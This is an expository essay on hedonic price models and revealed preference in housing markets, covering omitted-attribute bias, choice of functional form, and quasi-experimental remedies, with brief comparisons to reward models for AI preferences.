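# Inferring what people value from their market choices when key attributes are unobserved

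## How a price can show what a buyer values

Revealed preference means inferring what people prefer from what they choose rather than from what they say. It is most useful for things that nobody sells separately. The usual example is clean air, which people can get by buying a house where the air is cleaner.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two houses that differ only in air quality and price. One has an air-quality score of 40 (out of 100, higher is cleaner) and costs $280,000. The other has a score of 50 and costs $325,000. She buys the cheaper one. Her choice alone shows only that ten more points of clean air were worth at most $45,000 to her. They could have been worth $44,000 or nothing. If she had bought the other house, we would know they were worth at least $45,000. To estimate the actual value, economists also use all the other houses she could have bought and their prices.

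AI researchers now face the same task. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so developers try to infer it from behaviour. Some train a reward model, which predicts which of two AI outputs a person would prefer. Others use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind observed behaviour. Economists have inferred what people value from house prices for about fifty years, using choices where the buyers' own money was at stake, and their colleagues have looked hard for mistakes. In both fields, the analyst sees the choice and some features of the options but has to assume how the person chose among them, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong conclusion about what people value.

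### From asparagus to house prices

An attribute is any feature of an option that may matter to the chooser, such as a house's floor area or the air around it. An attribute of a place, such as clean air or low crime, is also called an amenity. The hedonic price function relates a good's market price to all its attributes. An attribute's implicit price is the slope of this function in that attribute, or how much one more unit of it adds to the good's price.

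Economists estimated implicit prices decades before they had a theory to interpret them. In *Quality as a Determinant of Vegetable Prices* (1929), Frederick Waugh studied asparagus, tomatoes and cucumbers in the Boston wholesale market. He proposed his statistics as an alternative to "compiling the reported likes and dislikes of individuals", which is already the idea of revealed preference. A year later, in *The Relation of Quality to the Price of Farm Products*, Waugh (1930) reported that Boston buyers paid about 38 cents more per dozen bunches for each extra inch of green on asparagus. Growers in nearby Middlesex County changed their methods to earn the premium. The premium was small in Worcester, and there was practically none in Springfield. An implicit price is therefore specific to its market and can differ widely even within Massachusetts.

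The name "hedonic" came from the car industry. Andrew Court, an economist at the Automobile Manufacturers Association, was annoyed by an official price index. The index had risen 45% for one leading make between 1925 and 1935, while list prices for comparable body types had fallen by 9 to 16% and the cars had become far better. In *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples* (1939), Court proposed a regression of car prices on weight, wheelbase and horsepower, so that an index could compare equivalent cars. He also inferred value from price, reasoning that if two cars are identical except that one has 20 more horsepower and costs $30 more, each extra horsepower costs the buyer $1.50 and is "presumably worth" that to him.

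Court did not defend that "presumably", although much depends on it, and his own results gave a reason for caution. In his regressions, each extra hundred pounds of weight went with a price roughly 2 to 6% higher, yet he conceded that weight in itself is undesirable in a car. Heavier cars probably cost more because they had other features that buyers wanted and Court had not measured.

Economists then mostly ignored the method for twenty years. Goodman (1998), in *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis*, attributes this partly to the labour of running such regressions on office calculators. Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, revived it. Improvements in quality accounted for the whole apparent rise in American car prices between 1950 and 1960 when valued at the implicit prices of 1950, and for a little over half when valued at those of 1960. Griliches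 interpreted such results more carefully than Court, asking what a car with given attributes would have cost and setting aside whether buyers were "right" to pay it. Griliches (1991), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, still held that the method estimates the prices consumers face, and that recovering their tastes from such data alone is unlikely except in special cases.

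There was still no argument for reading a price as a value. Lancaster (1966), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, supplied part of one by assuming that people want goods for their attributes. Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, modeled such buyers in a market with competing sellers and worked out what the resulting prices reveal.

### Why the price slope equals the buyer's valuation

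In Rosen's model, a buyer with income y buys one house and spends the rest, x, on everything else. If we hold every attribute of the house fixed except its air score, z, the hedonic price function is p(z), and the buyer has x = y − p(z) left over. Her satisfaction, or utility, is U(x, z). She is one of many buyers, so she takes the price schedule as given.

Suppose she considers a house with slightly cleaner air. Each extra unit of z raises her utility by ∂U/∂z. It also costs her p′(z) dollars, the slope of the schedule, and each of those dollars would have brought ∂U/∂x of utility if she had spent it on something else. If the gain exceeds the loss she should move up the schedule, and if it falls short she should move down. At the house she likes best the two must balance:

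∂U/∂z = p′(z) × ∂U/∂x

Dividing both sides by ∂U/∂x gives Rosen's condition:

p′(z) = (∂U/∂z) / (∂U/∂x)

The left-hand side is the implicit price of clean air at the house she chose. The right-hand side is her marginal willingness to pay, which is the most other spending she would give up for one more unit of clean air, starting from what she now has. Nobody can observe her willingness to pay, but an analyst can estimate the implicit price from sales records.

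Rosen also showed the result graphically. A bid curve θ(z) gives the most a buyer could pay for each level z of an attribute while keeping her utility fixed at u, so U(y − θ, z) = u. Its slope is her marginal willingness to pay. A lower bid curve leaves her better off because she pays less for the same house. She therefore wants the lowest one that still reaches the market's price schedule, and that curve touches the schedule at a single point. Because the two curves are smooth and don't cross there, the slope of the schedule equals her marginal willingness to pay, which economists call the tangency condition. Sellers have offer curves that touch the schedule from the other side.

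Some invented numbers make it concrete. Let the price schedule be p(z) = 200,000 + 50z², which gives the two prices in the opening example: $280,000 at a score of 40 and $325,000 at 50. Its slope is 100z, so at 40 the implicit price of clean air is $4,000 a point. Suppose that another point is worth 8,000 − 100z dollars to the buyer, so that she values each one a little less than the one before. Setting 100z equal to 8,000 − 100z gives z = 40. The neighbouring houses confirm it:

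| Air score | Change in price | Change in the value of the air to her | Net gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | −$3,950 | −$4,050 | −$100 |
| 40 (chosen) | – | – | – |
| 41 | +$4,050 | +$3,950 | −$100 |

An analyst who knows the prices but not the buyer's tastes can use the houses she passed over to bound what clean air is worth to her. She passed over the house at 41, so the next point of clean air was worth at most $4,050 to her. She also passed over the house at 39, so the last point she bought was worth at least $3,950. The two houses in the opening example gave only an upper bound of $45,000 on the value of ten points. A full range of houses gives both upper and lower bounds, and the smaller the differences in air quality between houses, the closer both bounds are to $4,000 per point.

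A second buyer, who values another point at 12,000 − 100z dollars, chooses a score of 60, pays $380,000 and has a marginal willingness to pay of $6,000. The analyst can tell the two buyers apart because the price schedule is curved. If it were a straight line, all buyers would face the same slope and would seem to value clean air equally at the margin. Rosen saw no reason to expect a straight line, because buyers cannot take packages apart and recombine them. For example, two six-foot cars cannot replace a twelve-foot one, because a person cannot drive both at once.

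The result holds only at the margin. Murphy (2025), in *Hedonics and Sorting*, gives the example of a household that has 10 units of an amenity and a marginal willingness to pay of $50. It would pay $50 to go from 10 units to 11, but the slope at that one point is not enough to determine what it would pay to go from 10 to 15, which depends on how its valuation changes along the way. In the air-quality example, a buyer who valued every point at $4,000 would also have chosen the house at 40. Distinguishing her from the original buyer requires estimating a whole demand curve for the attribute, which takes more information or stronger assumptions.

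*Best Practices for Using Hedonic Property Value Models to Measure Willingness to Pay* (Bishop, Kuminoff and colleagues, 2020) describes the three steps of the procedure in applied work. The analyst estimates the price function from recorded sales, differentiates it with respect to the amenity, and takes the slope at each buyer's house as that buyer's marginal willingness to pay. Researchers have done this thousands of times since the 1970s, and the results inform lawsuits and public policy.

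### What the argument assumes

The step from slope to valuation assumes that the buyer picks the house she likes best among those she can afford. It also depends on five other premises.

- Buyers are fully informed. They know how much of each attribute every house has. Misinformation breaks this premise: a buyer who wrongly believes the air is clean will pay a clean-air price for dirty air.
- Buyers can move freely. This does not require moving to cost nothing. As Bishop and colleagues point out, a fixed cost of moving does no harm, since the buyer pays it whichever house she picks. Exclusion does break the premise, for instance when discrimination keeps some people from buying or renting certain houses.
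- Buyers can choose any level of each attribute. Gaps in the menu break this one. If a town has houses only at scores of 40 and 50, the analyst is back to a ceiling or a floor. Rosen admitted that assuming a continuous range of products was "an enormous simplification".
- All buyers face one price schedule, so that identical houses sell for the same price throughout the market. Lumping markets together breaks it. Sales from several cities, or from a decade of boom and bust, may come from several schedules, and an average of their slopes need not match the price any buyer faced. A common safeguard is to study one metropolitan area over a few years.
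- The analyst measures the schedule correctly. The main threat here is an omitted attribute, one that influenced the price but is missing from the data. If districts with cleaner air also have better schools and the analyst has no data on schools, the estimated price of air will include part of the price of schooling. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias.

Better sales records can help with the last two. They do nothing for a buyer who was misinformed or turned away.

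### When the options are few

Many choices are among a few separate options rather than along a continuous range. A family may compare three neighbourhoods, and a person rating AI outputs usually compares two. For such cases economists use a random utility model, in which each option's value has a part the analyst sees and a part only the chooser sees, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Murphy argues that this approach and the hedonic one are closer than many economists suppose. Both are revealed preference methods, and in both the household responds to prices it cannot change. One practical difference is that the hedonic analyst must estimate what a slightly different house would have cost, while an analyst studying a choice among listed options can read the alternatives' prices directly.

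Write the value of option j as V(j) + e(j), where V(j) is the measured part and e(j) the hidden part. Since the analyst cannot see e(j), the model can give only the probability of each choice. Suppose that the hidden parts are independent of one another and all follow the same distribution, a slightly lopsided bell shape that statisticians call type I extreme value. The probability of choosing j then takes a simple form, the logit rule, which machine learning researchers know as softmax:

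P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [sum of exp(V(k)) over all options k]

With only two options, A and B, this becomes P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(B) − V(A))).

If the measured value of each of the two houses is 0.4 for each point of air quality minus 0.1 for each $1,000 of price, the cleaner house gains 4 for its ten extra points and loses 4.5 for its extra $45,000. Its measured value is therefore 0.5 lower, and the formula gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38%, of being chosen. The other 62% of buyers take the cheaper house.

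The analyst has to work backwards from choices to weights, and one pair of houses is not enough because a single percentage cannot determine two unknown weights. Suppose that in a second pair the same ten points of clean air add only $35,000 to the price, and 62% of buyers now choose the cleaner house. The logarithm of the odds of choosing it has risen from −0.5 to +0.5, so the $10,000 reduction in the price difference counts for 1, and each $1,000 counts for 0.1. The $35,000 difference then counts for 3.5, so the ten points must count for 4, or 0.4 each, to leave log odds of +0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.1 gives a marginal willingness to pay of $4,000 a point, the same as before (the numbers were picked to agree). This calculation uses how often people chose each house and does not need the slope of a price schedule.

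The ratio is more informative than either weight alone, because the size of the weights depends on how spread out the hidden influences on choice are. If they were twice as spread out, both estimated weights would halve, but the ratio would stay at $4,000. The overall level of value can't be estimated from choices either, since adding the same amount to every option's value changes no probability. The simple version also gives everyone the same weights, while richer versions let them vary. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), for example, start from a distribution of preferences over products and add up individual choices to get market demand.

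Developers who train reward models on pairs of AI outputs commonly use the two-option formula, with a score for each output in place of V. The hidden part e(j) covers only unrecorded influences that are unrelated to the recorded ones, though it can appear to cover everything the analyst failed to record. For example, it does not cover unrecorded school quality when districts with clean air also tend to have good schools.

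## Attributes that buyers see and the analyst does not

No sales record describes a house completely. Bajari, Cooley and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory-Based Approach to Hedonic Price Regressions with Time-Varying Unobserved Product Attributes*, give curb appeal and state of repair as examples of omitted attributes. Anyone who visits the house can see them and buyers pay for them, but the economist who later studies the sale has no data on them.

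How an attribute affects the estimates depends on who can see it and how well.

- Buyers see it and the analyst does not. The price reflects the attribute, so the analyst may credit its value to something else. Only this case is an omitted attribute in the strict sense.
- The analyst sees it and buyers do not. A laboratory may have found a pollutant in the tap water that residents have never heard of. However harmful it is, it won't lower the price, and a slope of zero would reflect ignorance rather than indifference. Bishop and colleagues therefore advise studying amenities that buyers can plausibly observe.
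- Neither sees it. Undiscovered contamination under a garden may harm the family, but it has no effect on the price or on the analyst's estimates.
- Both see it, but the analyst's figure is wrong. Analysts often give each house the smog reading from the nearest monitor, which may be miles away. Purely random errors in an air score pull the estimated price of clean air towards zero. If the analyst measures schools badly instead, the part of school quality that she misses behaves like an omitted attribute.

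Buyers' mistaken beliefs are a separate problem from omitted-variable bias, which can arise even when every buyer is perfectly informed. When buyers hold mistaken beliefs, their choices may not reflect what they value.

### How the bias arises

Suppose in some town each unit of clean air adds $2,000 to the price of a house and each unit of school quality adds $5,000. The analyst has data on air but not on schools. Districts with cleaner air also tend to have better schools, with school quality rising by 0.6 units on average for each unit of clean air.

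If one typical district has air ten units cleaner than another, its schools will be about six units better. Its houses will cost $20,000 more because of the air and $30,000 more because of the schools. The analyst sees only the $50,000 difference in price and the ten-unit difference in air, and concludes that clean air is worth $5,000 a unit, two and a half times the true figure of $2,000.

The general formula takes only a few lines. The price depends on both attributes, plus other influences e that are unrelated to either:

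price = a + b × air + c × schools + e

School quality has its own average relationship with air, where v is whatever part of school quality does not move with air:

schools = g + d × air + v

Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

price = (a + c × g) + (b + c × d) × air + (c × v + e)

Everything in the last bracket is uncorrelated with air, so a regression of price on air alone has the slope b + c × d. The true implicit price is b, and the bias is c × d, the value of the missing attribute multiplied by how much of it comes with each unit of the measured one. In the example, the slope is 2,000 + 5,000 × 0.6 = 5,000. This formula for the bias is older than hedonic pricing. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces a special case to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1925, four years before Waugh published his study of asparagus.

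The error matters most when someone acts on the estimate. If the town cleans its air by one unit without changing its schools, each household gains about $2,000, not the $5,000 the analyst predicted.

### When the sign reverses and when the bias vanishes

The bias depends on d, the link between air quality and school quality, which could easily differ in another town. If the cleanest air is in the countryside and the best schools are in the city, d is negative.

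| Change in school quality with each unit of clean air | Estimated price of clean air | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | $5,000 | +$3,000 |
| 0 | $2,000 | none |
| −0.4 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| −0.6 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |

In the bottom row, buyers appear to pay to avoid clean air, although every buyer in the town likes it. Court's car regressions probably had the opposite problem, putting a positive price on weight even though nobody wanted a heavier car.

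The bias is zero if either factor is zero, meaning that buyers don't care about the missing attribute or that it has no average tendency to rise or fall with the measured one. The second condition can hold even when the two attributes are closely related. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the hidden variable completely determines the measured one and still causes no bias. In housing, this could happen in a town where the air is cleanest in both the best and the worst school districts and dirtiest in the middling ones. If the pattern is symmetrical, the two halves cancel and d is zero.

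When several attributes are missing, their biases add up and can cancel by chance, so correcting one omission can make the estimate worse. Suppose that commutes are also missing from the data, that each extra minute of commuting lowers the price by $3,000, and that commutes are one minute longer for each extra unit of clean air. The estimate for air is then $2,000 + $3,000 − $3,000 = $2,000, which is correct. If the analyst obtains data on schools but not on commutes, and commutes are unrelated to schools once air is held fixed, her estimate falls to −$1,000.

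Real regressions include many measured attributes. The formula still holds, but d becomes the link between air quality and schools among houses that are alike in those attributes. More controls help if they account for that link. But Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that if the controls explain nearly all the differences in air quality, the analyst has little variation left, which magnifies the effect of any attribute still missing.

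Nobody can calculate d for an attribute they haven't measured, so economists often ask how strong the hidden attributes would have to be to overturn a result. The economist Emily Oster's popular measure compares how strongly the factor under study is related to hidden influences and to measured ones. Researchers usually publish the ratio at which the effect would be exactly zero, and regard a result as robust if that ratio is above 1. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, showed that a result can pass this test and still not be robust, because the corrected estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero as the ratio changes. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, hidden influences would have had to be 32 times as strong as the measured ones to make the effect zero, but only 0.59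 times as strong to reverse it. Masten and Poirier also proved that the reversal point is never above 1 unless the researcher separately limits how large the bias can be.

### Why good things come together in housing

Housing attributes are almost never distributed at random, so bias is more than a minor worry. The usual assumption in a simple regression is that hidden attributes have the same average level whatever the measured ones are. As Bajari and colleagues put it, this would mean that small homes in poor neighbourhoods have as much curb appeal, on average, as million-dollar homes in exclusive ones.

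Observed and unobserved attributes can be correlated partly because of geography. Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010), in *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust...?*, used data on about 104,000 house sales in Wake County, North Carolina. Houses far from a shopping centre also tended to be far from a park (a correlation of 0.73) and to have long commutes (0.77). An analyst without data on distance to shopping would mistake some of the value of living near a shopping centre for the value of a short commute.

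Residents add to the pattern because people with more money can outbid others for places with clean air, and then vote for well-funded schools and pay the taxes that support them. Amenities also affect each other. Traffic makes the air worse, for example, and when a polluting factory leaves a neighbourhood, wealthier households may move in and bring further changes. An analyst who follows the neighbourhood over time will then see several amenities change together.

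Banzhaf (2003), in *Hedonic Pricing in Realistic Urban Structures*, tabulated these links for about 39,000 houses in the Los Angeles area. Places with fewer smog alerts had more teachers per pupil, higher test scores and less crime, but also older houses on smaller lots. Most of these correlations were between 0.15 and 0.3 in absolute value. Even a correlation this modest can produce a large bias if buyers care much more about the missing attribute than about the measured one.

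The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict. Leaving out crime would usually exaggerate the value of clean air, since dirty industrial areas often have more crime. But Bajari and colleagues studied home sales in the San Francisco Bay Area between 1990 and 2006 and found that ignoring hidden attributes that changed over time considerably understated the benefits of cutting pollution. This could happen if places that were becoming more attractive in other ways were also becoming more polluted.

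### More sales and better predictions do not fix it

With more sales, the estimate converges to $5,000 rather than the true $2,000, because the bias formula applies to the whole population of houses as well as to any sample from it. With 100 sales the analyst might report $5,000 give or take $4,000, a range that includes the true value. With 10,000 similar sales the margin would shrink to about $400, and the range would exclude the true value. A more flexible statistical method does not solve the problem either. Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the bias formula to machine-learned models, where the true effect likewise cannot be recovered from the observed data alone. The analyst needs different data, such as school records, or an assumption about how much the hidden attributes could matter.

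In *Recovering Direct Price Effects of Environmental Amenities in Housing Markets*, Chen, Mair and Moeltner (2026) tested how accurately standard methods recover a known price effect, using over a million real sales in upstate New York from 1990 to 2024. They placed 30 imaginary amenities at random on the map, raised the price of every later sale within three kilometres by 5%, and used the methods to estimate that increase. Over 500 repetitions, the better methods missed it by an average of 37 to 54% of its size, depending on the method and the sample. Their estimates were typically two to three percentage points too high or too low.

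Some of that error was ordinary noise, because it fell from about 54% to 44% in runs with at least 3,000 affected sales. The amount of data was not the only limit, though, since dropping the sales from the 1990s in those larger runs cut the error of the best conventional regression from 44% to 39%. Adding data on distances to roads, water and other features cut the error of a machine-learning method from 43% to 39%, but barely changed that of the conventional regression. Because the sites were random, hidden differences between neighbourhoods could push the estimate up in one run and down in the next. An analyst studying a real amenity has the equivalent of only one run, and the site is rarely random.

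A model can predict prices accurately and still be wrong about what buyers value. In the town with the missing school data, a slope of $5,000 predicts prices better than the true $2,000 would, because clean air is a sign of good schools, which buyers pay for. That slope works for an estate agent who wants to know what a house will sell for. The prediction fails only when something changes the air and not the schools, which is usually the case a policymaker cares about.

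Banzhaf found a similar gap between prediction and valuation even when every attribute was observed. He simulated a housing market with 1,000 Los Angeles houses and buyers whose tastes he had set, so he knew the true values. A common form of regression explained 94% of the variation in prices, but it underestimated the average value of clean air by 26% and put a slightly negative value on public safety, which buyers on average wanted. When he shuffled the air scores at random among the houses, which removed their correlation with the other attributes, the error for air fell to about 1%. He thought the most likely explanation was that buyers gave priority to things like schools and house size and accepted whatever air quality came with them. The paper was an early draft with only five runs of each scenario, so the percentages are rough.

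### Does a simpler formula reduce the damage?

Even with complete data, the analyst must choose a formula for the price schedule. In a linear form, each unit of clean air adds the same dollar amount to the price. In a semi-log form it adds the same percentage, and in a log-log form each 1% improvement in air quality adds the same percentage. A quadratic form includes squares and products of the attributes, so the price of clean air can depend on, say, the size of the house. With Box-Cox versions of the linear and quadratic forms, the analyst estimates from the data how strongly to transform the variables. Theory gives little guidance on which form to choose, and nobody knows buyers' true valuations in actual sales, so researchers have compared the formulas in simulated markets.

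Cropper, Deck and McConnell (1988), in *On the Choice of Functional Form for Hedonic Price Functions*, ran the first influential test. They took 200 houses with attributes from actual sales in Baltimore, gave 200 simulated households known tastes, and had the households bid until every house went to the highest bidder. They fitted six formulas to the resulting prices and compared the slopes with what the households would have paid for a little more of each attribute.

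When the regressions included every attribute, more flexible functional forms were more accurate. In one set of runs, the two Box-Cox forms missed the true valuations by 13 to 14% on average, while the linear, semi-log and log-log forms missed by about 50%. The ranking changed when Cropper and colleagues left out an attribute or replaced it with a rough substitute. When they used the number of rooms instead of floor area, the two quadratic forms underestimated the value of one neighbourhood attribute, the percentage of households with children, by about 600%. Buyers cared very little about that attribute, so even a small dollar error would be a large percentage error. But the quadratic forms also came last or second to last in most of the other tests with missing data.

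The likely reason is that a quadratic form calculates each implicit price from many coefficients. A missing attribute can bias all of them, and the errors may not cancel. A full quadratic in twelve attributes has about 90 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 200 houses. Cropper and colleagues recommended the linear Box-Cox form. Of 69 house-price studies that cited their paper over the next twenty years, 80% used an even simpler linear, semi-log or log-log form.

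Kuminoff and colleagues, who did that count, doubted that the advice still applied. Cropper and colleagues had left out features of the house, such as lot size, while most later studies were about neighbourhood amenities, where the concern was missing neighbourhood attributes. Sample sizes had also grown. So Kuminoff and colleagues built new simulated markets from the Wake County data, each with 2,000 houses, and ran 54,000 regressions in all. In the main test they hid three neighbourhood attributes: median income, the share of residents under 18, and distance to the nearest shopping centre.

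They also tried spatial fixed effects, a remedy that the earlier study had not considered. These give each census tract (a small statistical neighbourhood) its own price level, so the regression compares houses only with others in the same tract. This removes the effect of any unobserved attribute that is the same throughout a tract. The table gives the average error in willingness to pay across eleven attributes, over 100 simulated markets.

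| Formula | Nothing missing | Three attributes missing | Three missing, with tract controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 81% | 43% |
| Semi-log | 34% | 71% | 38% |
| Log-log | 37% | 78% | 40% |
| Box-Cox linear | 35% | 76% | 41% |
| Quadratic | 26% | 64% | 28% |
| Box-Cox quadratic | 13% | 71% | 26% |

Missing attributes raised the error of the most flexible form more than fivefold, the largest increase of any form. This agrees with the earlier finding, but the flexible form still did about as well as the simple ones, perhaps because 2,000 houses are enough to estimate the curves. With the tract controls, the two quadratic forms were clearly the most accurate. Keeping the formula simple, as the old advice recommended, had been a second-best way to limit the error from missing neighbourhood attributes, and controlling for location worked much better.

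Even with the controls, the average error for the most flexible form was twice what it had been with complete data, and the errors for some attributes were larger. When Kuminoff and colleagues hid three attributes at random and used tract controls with the Box-Cox quadratic form, the worst-estimated attribute was off by 57 to 74% on average, depending on the tastes they gave the buyers. A researcher usually wants to value one particular amenity and cannot know whether it is the one with the large error.

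Both studies also depend on how the researchers built their markets, and economists still disagree about what real price schedules look like. Standard regressions assume that amenities raise house prices proportionately, but Banzhaf and Mangum (2026) argue in *Capitalization as a Two-Part Tariff* that this assumption may be wrong. In their account, buyers pay a fixed entry price for access to a neighbourhood as well as a price for each unit of housing. They find this pattern across American cities, especially where land-use rules are strict or the housing stock is old.

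Tract controls remove all differences between tracts, including differences in the amenity under study, so economists cannot use them to value air quality that is uniform within each tract. They also do not account for unobserved differences between neighbouring houses, such as state of repair, or for changes in a neighbourhood over time. To address those problems, economists look for natural experiments, or for boundaries where one amenity changes abruptly and the rest do not.

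## Research designs that remove hidden attributes, and what they then measure

Economists have several ways to value an amenity when they cannot measure everything that buyers see. Each compares sales in which the hidden attributes should be the same, or should differ for reasons unrelated to the amenity. Each therefore depends on an assumption about unmeasured attributes. Designs that compare prices over time also raise the question of what a change in price measures.

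### Comparing houses that are close together

The simplest design uses neighbourhood dummies, which give every neighbourhood its own price level, as the tract controls did in the simulated Wake County markets. The analyst has to assume that any hidden attribute linked to the amenity is the same throughout each neighbourhood.

That assumption is safer for small neighbourhoods, but Bishop and colleagues point out that the amenity also varies less within them. If nine-tenths of the variation in air quality is between tracts, tract dummies discard that nine-tenths. Other things equal, this makes the margin of error about three times as wide, the same effect as discarding nine sales in ten. Bishop and colleagues suggest mapping the amenity before choosing the size of the areas.

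A boundary can help if the amenity changes abruptly there and little else does. Many American children must attend the school for the zone they live in, so similar houses on opposite sides of a street can come with different schools. Black (1999), in *Do Better Schools Matter?*, compared sales near such boundaries in the Boston suburbs. She gave each stretch of boundary its own price level to account for whatever the two sides shared, such as parks and commutes. She also used only boundaries inside school districts, so that taxes and school spending did not differ. Parents paid about 2.5% more for a house when the school's test scores were 5% higher, roughly half of what a regression without the boundary comparison implied.

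Kane, Riegg and Staiger (2006) found a larger correction in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, using sales from 1994 to 2001. A court had ordered the school district to desegregate, and the district drew its lines so that children from one neighbourhood often went to very different schools. House prices differed across the lines, but the effect of schools was only a quarter of the naive estimate. Part of that effect came from differences in residents and housing quality that had developed between the two sides. A boundary that at first separates only schools can therefore come to separate richer residents from poorer ones, and buyers may also pay for richer neighbours.

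### Comparing prices before and after a change

Air quality rarely differs sharply between the two sides of a street, so economists who study it often look at changes over time. If a house's hidden attributes and the amount buyers pay for them stay the same, their effect on the price cancels when the analyst subtracts the old price from the new one. The usual version, difference-in-differences, compares the price change in places where the amenity changed with the price change elsewhere. The analyst assumes that prices in both groups would have moved in parallel if the amenity had not changed.

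Pollution often falls because a factory has closed, which also affects house prices in other ways. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that shifts pollution but is unrelated to the hidden influences on prices. One comes from the US Clean Air Act, which imposes strict rules on polluters in "nonattainment" counties, where pollution exceeds a federal ceiling. Suppose that over a decade particulate pollution falls 10% more in these counties than elsewhere, and house prices rise 3% more. If the rules affected prices only by cleaning the air, each 1% cut in particulates added about 0.3% to prices.

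Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, applied this reasoning to American counties between 1970 and 1980. They estimated that each 1% cut in particulates raised house values by 0.20 to 0.35%, and they associated the mid-1970s rules with a $45 billion rise in housing values in the regulated counties. Their estimates also varied much less with the choice of model than those from older methods, which sometimes implied that buyers preferred dirty air.

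Critics have questioned the data and the instrument. Chay and Greenstone used county medians of owner-reported home values, not sale prices, and had to treat the whole United States as one housing market for a decade. They also inferred each county's regulatory status from pollution monitors. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, checked this against official records and found that before 1978 the government assigned status to whole regions, not to single counties. When counties are grouped by official status, the two groups were already on different pollution paths before the rules began, so the comparison is invalid. Grouping them by inferred status gives parallel paths beforehand and a faster fall in pollution in the dirty counties afterward, probably because regulators concentrated on the most polluted counties in each region. The instrument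 therefore remains usable, although it reflects high monitor readings more than legal status.

The same study estimated that nonattainment left the affected counties with about 525,000 fewer manufacturing jobs than they would otherwise have had, averaged over 1978 to 1988. If lost jobs hold down local house prices, the rules affect prices through employment as well as air quality, and the estimated value of clean air will be too low. Most of the job loss came too late to matter much for Chay and Greenstone's estimate, but it is a concern for studies that use the same instrument for later years.

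The parallel-paths assumption failed in a later episode. Sager and Singer (2023), in *Clean Identification?*, studied a rule on fine particles that took effect in 2005. Standard difference-in-differences overstated the resulting fall in pollution by a factor of three, because the dirtiest places were already getting cleaner faster than the rest. The method also found an "effect" when they applied it only to areas the rule had left alone. When they compared regulated and unregulated census tracts with similar starting pollution, the estimated price response to a 1% cut in fine particles rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. The estimate rose because it is the price gain divided by the fall in pollution, and the standard method had overstated that fall. Correcting the trend changed the estimate more than using the instrument had, which raised it from 0.5% to 0.8%.

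### Using what the last buyer paid

Subtracting old prices from new ones does not remove hidden attributes that change. Bajari and colleagues proposed using each house's previous sale price to account for these attributes when no natural experiment is available. If a house sold in 1998 for 10% more than expected from its recorded attributes, the buyer presumably saw something worth 10% that the records omit.

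Their method needs three assumptions. First, the price must reflect every attribute that buyers see. Second, the value of the hidden attributes must change over time according to a rule that the analyst can estimate. For instance, if 80% of a hidden premium lasts five years on average, the house with a 10% premium in 1998 should have an 8% premium in 2003. The actual premium will differ, perhaps because a noisy neighbour has moved in or someone has cut down the trees. Third, buyers must be rational, in the sense that nothing they knew in 1998 would have let them predict this difference.

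The method depends most on the third assumption. Pollution in 2003 may be related to the surprise, because a new factory brings noise as well as smoke. So Bajari and colleagues replaced the 2003 pollution level with the level someone could have predicted from information available at the first sale. If buyers are rational, that prediction is unrelated to the surprise.

In their Bay Area data, limited to homes that had sold twice, a 1% cut in coarse particles raised prices by 0.07%, a 1% cut in sulphur dioxide raised them by 0.16%, and a 1% cut in ozone raised them by 0.60%. These values were at the high end of earlier estimates.

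If a price is high only because the seller bargained well, this method attributes it to unobserved attributes such as curb appeal. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that negotiation affects prices, but argue that bargains are scarce in a market with many buyers and sellers. They could also partly test whether buyers are rational, because if buyers were missing predictable changes, some types of house would earn predictable excess returns. Their data were consistent with an efficient market.

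### How strong would a hidden attribute have to be?

An analyst who has no boundary, instrument or earlier sale to use can still run a sensitivity analysis, which tests how strong a hidden attribute would have to be to overturn a result. Oster's test, for example, extrapolates from measured attributes to hidden ones. If adding measured attributes that explain a lot of the variation in prices barely changes the estimated price of clean air, the analyst has some reason to think that hidden attributes would not change it much either.

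Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed another version, which describes a hidden attribute by two shares. A is the share of the differences in air quality that it would explain, after accounting for the measured attributes. P is the share of the differences in price that it would explain, after accounting for the measured attributes and the air. With n sales, the largest bias it could cause is approximately:

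bias = standard error × √(n × P × A / (1 − A))

In the town where the analyst had no school data, she estimated that clean air was worth $5,000 a unit, when the true figure was $2,000. With 10,000 sales, her margin of error was about $400, so her standard error was about $200. The bias from a hidden attribute, in dollars, is then 20,000 × √(P × A / (1 − A)), where P and A are the shares of the differences in price and air quality that the attribute explains. To account for the whole $5,000, a hidden attribute would have to explain about 22% of the differences in both air quality and price.

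To judge whether 22% is a lot, she can compare it with attributes that other people have measured. In Banzhaf's Los Angeles data, smog had correlations of up to about 0.3 with most other neighbourhood attributes, which corresponds to an A of 9%. P would then have to be 63%. Few single attributes explain that much of the price, so she could reasonably conclude that buyers pay something for clean air.

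She would be right about that but wrong about the amount. With A at 9%, a P of only 23% is enough to cause the $3,000 error that the missing school data produced. So a result can easily pass the usual test of whether a hidden attribute could reduce it to zero, and still be two and a half times too high. More sales don't help either. With 100 sales, the standard error is ten times as large and √n is a tenth as large, so the required shares are the same.

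### When the price schedule moves

A before-and-after study that deals with hidden attributes perfectly measures capitalization, the change in property prices that follows a change in an amenity. Capitalization may not equal willingness to pay, though researchers have often read it that way. Rosen's argument applies to a buyer facing one price schedule at one time, and a policy that changes an amenity can also change the schedule.

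This can happen because parents may pay less for a slightly better school once good schools become common. Families also move in response to the change, and their incomes and information may change. The prices of other attributes can shift too. For example, if crime falls, buyers may pay less for a fence. As a result, prices can change even for houses where the amenity stayed the same, which the study uses for comparison.

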